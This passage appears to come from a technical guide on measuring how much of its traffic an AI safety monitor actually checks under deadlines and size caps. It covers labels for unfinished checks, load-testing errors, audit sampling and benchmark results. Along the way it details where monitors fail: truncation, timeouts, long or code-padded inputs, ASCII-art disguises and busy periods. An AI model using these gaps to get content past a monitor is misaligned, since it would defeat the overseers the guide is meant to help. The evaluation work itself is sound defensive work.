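The difficulty bands can't be based on the live check's own latency. That would be circular, and because latency depends on traffic, the same message could be rated easy at one time of day and hard at another. The table lists five alternatives.

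| Measure | How to obtain it | What it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Count the tokens before any truncation | Rates short, puzzling messages as easy |
| Structural complexity | Count the turns, files or steps that the monitor must consider together | Rates a pile of simple parts as hard |
| Distance from usual traffic | Compare the input with an earlier month's inputs | Rates harmless new topics as hard |
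| Human judging time | Time several people on each input | Includes slow reading and distraction |
| Disagreement among monitors | Run several monitors with no deadline | Rates inputs that fool all of them as easy |

Length is the easiest measure of difficulty to compute for every input, including those the monitor never reads. But it would have been a poor guide to difficulty in Uber's test set, where the hardest messages to judge were short.

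Distance from usual traffic may also partly measure length. Ronchetti (2026), in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, studied a monitor that compares a language model's internal activity on a new prompt with its activity on 100 short stored examples. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the average acceptable prompt of similar length scored 0.84 against the average acceptable example. Prompts of 257 to 1,000 tokens scored 0.18, and longer ones 0.26. Subject matter may explain some of the drop, because the benchmark combines six sources. An evaluator can reduce the effect of length by comparing each input with ordinary traffic of about the same length.

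Disagreement between monitors fails as a measure of difficulty when they miss the same inputs. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 19 monitors on disguised harmful requests, including some in ASCII art, where keyboard characters form the shapes of letters. Seventeen monitors caught fewer than half of the ASCII art requests. The monitors would mostly agree that such a request is harmless, so a disagreement score would rate it as easy.

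Human judging time is the measure closest to what people mean by difficulty, but it is expensive to collect. Individual times also vary widely, as in Davidson's moderation study, so several people would have to judge each input. This is practical only for a sample.

A reasonable compromise is to record length for all traffic and one other measure, such as how long people take to judge an input, for a random sample. The evaluator can then compare inputs of similar length that take people different amounts of time to judge. If the monitor finishes fewer checks on the inputs that take longer, complexity reduces coverage independently of length.

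The evaluator should fix the band boundaries before looking at coverage figures, because a convenient choice of boundary can hide a gap. If only inputs over 30,000 tokens time out, a "long" band that starts at 1,000 tokens may look well covered.

### Recording what happened to every input

The operator should give every input one of five labels. This table divides the 20,000 hard requests from the three-band example among those labels, using invented counts.

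| Label | Meaning | Hard requests |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | The monitor read everything and gave a usable verdict in time | 8,000 |
| Truncated | The monitor read only part of the input | 3,000 |
| Timed out | No verdict arrived by the deadline | 5,000 |
| Over the cap | The system didn't submit the input because of its size | 3,500 |
| Never sent | The input bypassed the monitor for another reason | 500 |

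Coverage is 8,000 out of 20,000, or 40 percent. An operator who counted only the requests that reached the monitor would report 50 percent. Treating truncated checks as completed would raise that to 69 percent, and also dropping the timeouts, which have no verdict to score, would give 100 percent. The denominator therefore has to include every request the application received, including those that ended in a crash or an unreadable verdict, with the reason noted.

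The monitor's log can't supply all five labels because it has no entry for inputs that never reached the monitor. The total number of inputs has to come from the application or from the gateway in front of the monitor. At Uber, Pal and colleagues record the decision, policy version, latency and outcome of every interaction the guardrail processes, but they count rejections for length separately. Computing coverage by band would therefore require combining the two records.

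*No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), a paper on auditing AI agents for damage, describes software that follows a similar rule for test runs. If a database check takes more than 30 seconds, the software records a failed check, not a pass. The program that collects the results also requires exactly the planned number of runs. The researchers found that a misspelled server name in a settings file could have removed a check without warning and turned a failure into a pass. None of their 76 checks had this mistake, but the software now looks for it.

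Recording every unfinished check as a failure can also mislead. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes a testing system in which a network outage caused 109 failed results unrelated to the model. The system now records such cases as inconclusive.

Truncated checks are easy to mislabel as completed. One component of the monitor in Ronchetti's study reads only the first 256 tokens of an input. In a test of whether source passages supported an AI's answers, the passage came first, so truncation removed the question and answer from 61 to 66 percent of medium-length inputs and from every input over 1,000 tokens. The component still produced scores for these inputs without the answers it was supposed to check.

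The same cut had little effect on a test of harmful content, because the harmful topic usually ran through the whole text. The operator should therefore log how many tokens arrived and how many the monitor processed, and report truncated checks separately.

If a monitor keeps working after the deadline, the operator should also store the late verdict. That verdict doesn't count towards coverage, but it shows whether the monitor would have flagged the input with more time.

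### Load tests that leave out slow requests

To test a monitor before launch, evaluators use a load-testing program that sends requests and times the responses. Many of these programs wait for each response before sending the next request. When the monitor stalls, the program stops sending, so the results omit the requests that would have waited longest. Tene (2013) named this error in *Coordinated Omission*.

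*Coordinated Omission in NoSQL Database Benchmarking* (Friedrich, Wingerath and Ritter, 2017) illustrates the problem with a program that should send a request every 100 milliseconds to a database that freezes for one second. The program records a single one-second delay, and its next request is fast. Independent users would have kept sending requests during the freeze, so ten requests would have waited, the first for 1,000 milliseconds, the next for 900, and so on down to 100.

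Suppose the test lasts 20 seconds and the deadline is 150 milliseconds. The program would report one missed deadline in 200 requests, or 0.5 percent, when independent users would have experienced nine missed deadlines, or 4.5 percent.

Tene found a more extreme case in published tests of logging software. Ten recorded calls had each taken about half a second, during which the program should have made more than 5,000 further measurements. Including the missing measurements would have raised the 99.99th percentile at least 35,000-fold. Tene notes that discarding 3 million of the 5 million measurements at random would hardly have changed the results. The results were distorted because the measurements were lost exactly when the system was slow. Deadlines distort a monitor's accuracy figures in the same way if the evaluator scores only finished checks.

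The remedy is to schedule each request in advance and send it on time, whether or not earlier responses have arrived. The tool in *Load Testing for Machine Learning Model Serving Systems at Scale* (2026) works this way. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends measuring latency from the intended sending time and discarding or separately analysing the warm-up period.

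Correcting the start times afterwards is less accurate than sending requests on schedule. Friedrich and colleagues found that a program using this correction sent all its delayed requests in a burst once the database recovered. The burst created extra load, and the corrected latencies were generally higher than those from a program that kept to its schedule.

The testing program can also be the bottleneck. In *Identifying and Mitigating Systemic Measurement Bias in Production LLM Inference Benchmarks*, Chandrasekar and Kramberger (2026) set several programs to send 1,000 requests a second to a simulated server that answered almost instantly. Two widely used programs reached only 146 and 443. Programs that ran as a single process added between 8 milliseconds and 58 seconds of delay, which a user would have attributed to the server. The researchers' own program added 0.63 milliseconds. An evaluator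 can repeat this check with a dummy monitor that answers instantly, and should compare the number of requests sent with the number planned.

Testing programs may also shorten long inputs. Chandrasekar and Kramberger found that two programs given the same dataset differed by 50 percent in the number of input tokens they processed, and they list truncation among the likely causes. If a program cut every prompt to 1,000 tokens, the latency measured for the "long" band would be misleadingly low because the band would contain no long prompts.

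### Testing with the real deadline

The test should use the live system's deadline, size cap and hardware, and reproduce its traffic, including its busiest hour and its usual mix of lengths. The evaluator then adds harmful and harmless test inputs from every band. Sending the same long document repeatedly would make the monitor look faster than it is, because prefix caching would let it skip most of the processing after the first time. Chandrasekar and Kramberger recommend reporting how often the server reused cached text.

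For each band, the evaluator reports conditional coverage, the detection rate on finished checks and the catch rate. The formula for harm-weighted coverage assumes that the monitor finishes harmful and harmless inputs of the same kind equally often. This could be false if, for example, harmful requests lead a reasoning monitor to write more. The evaluator can check the assumption by reporting coverage separately for harmful and harmless inputs.

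The evaluator should compare each input's full latency with the deadline. Chandrasekar and Kramberger propose dividing latency by the number of tokens written, which helps when comparing servers. For a reasoning monitor, this would hide missed deadlines on inputs that need longer reasoning. A check that writes 50 tokens in 0.6 seconds would average 12 milliseconds per token, and one that writes 200 tokens in 2.1 seconds would average 10.5. The slower check would score better even though it would miss a one-second deadline.

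Designers of test sets often make harmful and harmless inputs equally long so that a monitor can't use length as a clue. The 3,600 medical prompts in *Multi-Tier Edge Triage* (2026) average 123.5 characters if harmful and 123.8 if harmless. An evaluator needs matched inputs like these to measure detection within a band, but also needs live traffic to measure how harm is spread across bands, because a matched set doesn't reflect whether long inputs are more often harmful in real traffic.

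The type of text used to lengthen an input also affects the detection rate. When Chen and colleagues hid harmful passages in real chat conversations, the average detection rate of six monitors fell from 69 percent at about 250 words to 27 percent at about 32,000. With computer code as the filler, it fell from 84 to 49 percent. A company whose users mostly submit code should therefore build its long test inputs from code.

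If the monitor finishes checking 40 percent of 200 harmful test inputs, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 33 to 47 percent. Narrowing that interval to 5 points either side takes nearly 400 harmful inputs in each difficulty band. In *Gate AI*, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) estimate intervals for their detector by recomputing each result on 10,000 random resamples. They resample each source and label separately so that rare groups don't disappear, and an evaluator could do the same with difficulty bands.

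These intervals are too narrow if the test inputs resemble one another. Waibl and colleagues made 6,406 test prompts by disguising 720 basic requests in different ways, and widened their intervals to account for the similarity. If results for prompts based on the same request had a correlation of 0.2, the 6,406 prompts would be about as informative as 2,500 unrelated ones. Requests in the same burst of traffic also tend to miss the deadline together, so the evaluator should repeat the test on several days.

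### Auditing what went unchecked

A load test estimates how often the monitor would finish checking harmful inputs, but to estimate how many of last month's unchecked inputs were harmful, the operator has to draw a random sample of them and have reviewers judge it without a deadline.

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar difficulty. A court learns whether a defendant would break the conditions of bail only if the judge releases that person. The researchers used the fact that some judges release more people than others. An operator could similarly use quiet times, when a monitor finishes more checks. If requests at quiet and busy times are alike, verdicts from the quiet times indicate what the monitor missed at busy ones. This method fails for inputs over a size cap, which go unchecked at any hour, and when attackers choose busy periods.

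A simple random sample of traffic contains very few hard, harmful requests. In the three-band example, 2 percent of requests are hard and 5 percent of those are harmful, so a random sample of 10,000 requests would include about 200 hard ones, of which about 10 would be harmful. If the operator instead drew a third of the sample from each band, it would include about 3,333 hard requests, of which about 167 would be harmful.

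Suppose the monitor had finished checking 40 percent of the harmful requests in each sample. If it had checked 4 of 10 harmful requests, the 95 percent interval for harm-weighted coverage in the hard band would run from 17 to 69 percent. If it had checked 67 of 167, the interval would run from 33 to 48 percent.

Sampling by band overrepresents hard requests, so the operator must correct for this when estimating totals. The standard method, from Horvitz and Thompson's *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement from a Finite Universe* (1952), weights each sampled item by the inverse of its chance of selection. One in 270 easy requests is sampled, so each sampled easy request counts as 270. Each sampled medium request counts as 24, and each sampled hard request counts as 6.

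If reviewers find 3 harmful easy requests, 17 medium ones and 167 hard ones, the estimated total is

3 × 270 + 17 × 24 + 167 × 6 = 2,220

The true number is 2,300. Without the weights, the operator would conclude that 1.87 percent of all requests were harmful, about eight times the true rate.

Sampling by band makes the estimated total only slightly less precise, with a standard error of about 510 harmful requests compared with 480 for a uniform sample. Most of the error comes from the easy band, where one more harmful request in the sample would raise the estimate by 270. An operator mainly interested in missed checks could also sample finished and unfinished checks separately within each band.

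If reviewers find nothing harmful in a random sample of 300 skipped inputs, they can say with 95 percent confidence that the harmful rate is below about 1 percent, because a rate of 1 percent would produce such a sample only about 5 percent of the time. Among 12,000 skipped inputs, up to about 120 could still be harmful. If reviewers recognise only half of all harmful inputs, the upper limit on the rate doubles to about 2 percent.

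Rerunning the same monitor without a deadline shows only what it would have flagged, not whether it would have been right. Similarly, Pal and colleagues note that the share of live requests a guardrail blocks doesn't show how often it is wrong. They have a stronger model classify unlabelled examples without seeing the guardrail's decisions. Independent reviewers then check the cases where the two models disagree and a sample of those where they agree. They include the sample because both models may miss the same attack.

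An audit also requires the text of the skipped inputs. Uber keeps only a sample of its content, removes or reduces sensitive details, and deletes it after a set period. Under a policy like this, the operator has to select the audit sample as requests arrive and include requests the guardrail rejects for length.

### Bounds without an audit

An evaluator who can't examine the skipped inputs can still calculate the lowest and highest share of harmful inputs that full checking would have flagged. Suppose the monitor finishes checking 40 percent of the harmful inputs in a difficulty band and flags 70 percent of those, which is 28 percent of all the harmful inputs in the band. Full checking would have flagged between 28 percent, if the monitor flagged none of the remaining inputs, and 88 percent, if it flagged all of them.

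Manski (1989) derived bounds of this kind in *Anatomy of the Selection Problem*. The gap between them equals the share of missing results, here 60 percentage points. Collecting more traffic doesn't narrow the gap, because the missing share stays the same. Only finishing more checks, auditing the skipped inputs or making an assumption can narrow it. If the evaluator assumes the skipped inputs are at least as hard to detect as the checked ones, the upper bound falls from 88 to 70 percent. This assumption is plausible for long inputs, but it wouldn't hold if server outages caused most of the missed checks.

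The example assumes that the evaluator knows how many harmful inputs went unchecked, as in a load test with labelled inputs. With live traffic and no audit, the evaluator does not know this number. Harm-weighted coverage in the hard band of the three-band example could then range from 3 to 100 percent, depending on how many of the 12,000 requests with unfinished checks are harmful.

Research on *selective prediction* examines a related trade-off in classifiers that may decline to answer. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) describes such a classifier by its coverage, the share of inputs it answers, and its risk, the error rate on those answers. A risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage. A classifier that declines its least certain cases usually makes fewer errors on the rest, so its error rate is hard to interpret without its coverage.

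An evaluator can draw a similar curve for a monitor by varying the deadline and plotting both the detection rate on finished checks and the catch rate. In the three-band example, removing the deadline would raise the catch rate but lower the detection rate, so an operator who looked only at the detection rate would conclude that the deadline had improved the monitor. The comparison with selective prediction is imperfect because a deadline removes slow inputs, which are not necessarily the uncertain ones.

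### What published tests report

BELLS-O reports missing verdicts in unusual detail. Waibl and colleagues compared 33 monitors on detection, false alarms, latency and cost, and counted the replies with no usable verdict, giving the reason for each. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b gave no verdict on 19.7 percent of the prompts in the main test of user requests. Its number of missing verdicts varied from 260 to 299 across identical runs, so a single run would not have been enough to measure it reliably.

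The benchmark excludes these replies from its detection rates, whereas Chen and colleagues counted every unreadable answer as an error. The two studies' detection rates are therefore not directly comparable for monitors that often fail to answer.

Excluding missing verdicts can bias the results in either direction. On the disguised attacks and related tests, gpt-oss-20b refused to classify 4,827 prompts, only 86 of which were harmless. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 1,891 replies cut off before a verdict, more than half of them on harmless prompts. An application that blocked every prompt without a verdict would stop thousands of harmful prompts with gpt-oss-20b and about a thousand harmless ones with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

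BELLS-O reports the average latency of requests sent one at a time, so its figures don't show queueing delays or how slow the slowest checks are. The benchmark also doesn't cover live traffic, agents or attacks spread over several messages.

*Opir* (2026) reports latency at four input lengths, from 64 to 1,024 tokens. At 1,024 tokens, one of its monitors had a median latency of 25.7 milliseconds and a 95th percentile of 26.1. In Uber's load tests, by contrast, the 90th percentile was more than twice the median. The narrow spread in *Opir* suggests that each test used inputs of equal length, with little or no queueing. Such measurements are useful for comparing models but not for predicting missed deadlines.

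Other tests measure accuracy on long inputs. *AprielGuard* (2025) separately tests material up to 32,000 tokens long, including multi-turn conversations and incident reports. Chen and colleagues report each monitor's results at several lengths, which show large differences hidden by the averages. As inputs grew from about 250 to 32,000 words, WildGuard's detection rate fell from 86 percent to almost zero, while that of gpt-oss-safeguard-20b fell from 84 to 69 percent. Chen and colleagues also compare the computation two remedies need, but they count tokens processed rather than time taken, so the comparison doesn't show whether either remedy would meet a deadline.

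Ronchetti also reports results by input length, using a score for how well a monitor ranks harmful inputs above harmless ones, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On harmful content, with one of the two language models tested, the full monitor's score fell from 0.81 on short inputs to 0.76 on long ones. The score of the component that reads the model's internal activity fell from 0.78 to 0.59, but because of the other component, most of that drop didn't show in the full monitor's score. A ranking score doesn't measure what share of harmful inputs the monitor would flag at a particular threshold.

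Goehausen and Sousa test whether their detector gives higher scores to longer inputs. They check this both overall and within each dataset, because opposite biases in two datasets can cancel out in the overall result. In production, the detector splits inputs that are too long to read in one piece and takes the highest score among the parts. The tests don't cover this method, because all 12,111 test prompts were short enough to read whole.

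None of these tests appears to report how many harmful inputs of each length a monitor finishes checking before a deadline under production load. Multiplying one test's detection rate by another's coverage figure would not give a reliable estimate, because the tests used different inputs, hardware and traffic.

### A reporting table

An operator could publish a table like this for each band without revealing any user's text. The figures come from the invented examples in this section, and the bracketed ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals.

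| What to report | Hard band |
|---|---|
| Definition of the band, fixed in advance | More than 4,000 tokens |
| Test conditions | Deadline, size cap, requests per second and share of text cached |
| Completed | 8,000 of 20,000 |
| Truncated, timed out, over the cap, never sent | 3,000; 5,000; 3,500; 500 |
| Conditional coverage | 40% |
| Audit sample | 3,333 requests, 167 of them harmful |
| Harm-weighted coverage | 40% (33–48%) |
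| Detection rate on finished checks | 70% (58–80%) |
| Catch rate | 28% (22–35%) |
| Possible catch rate if every check had finished | 28–88% without rerunning the skipped checks |
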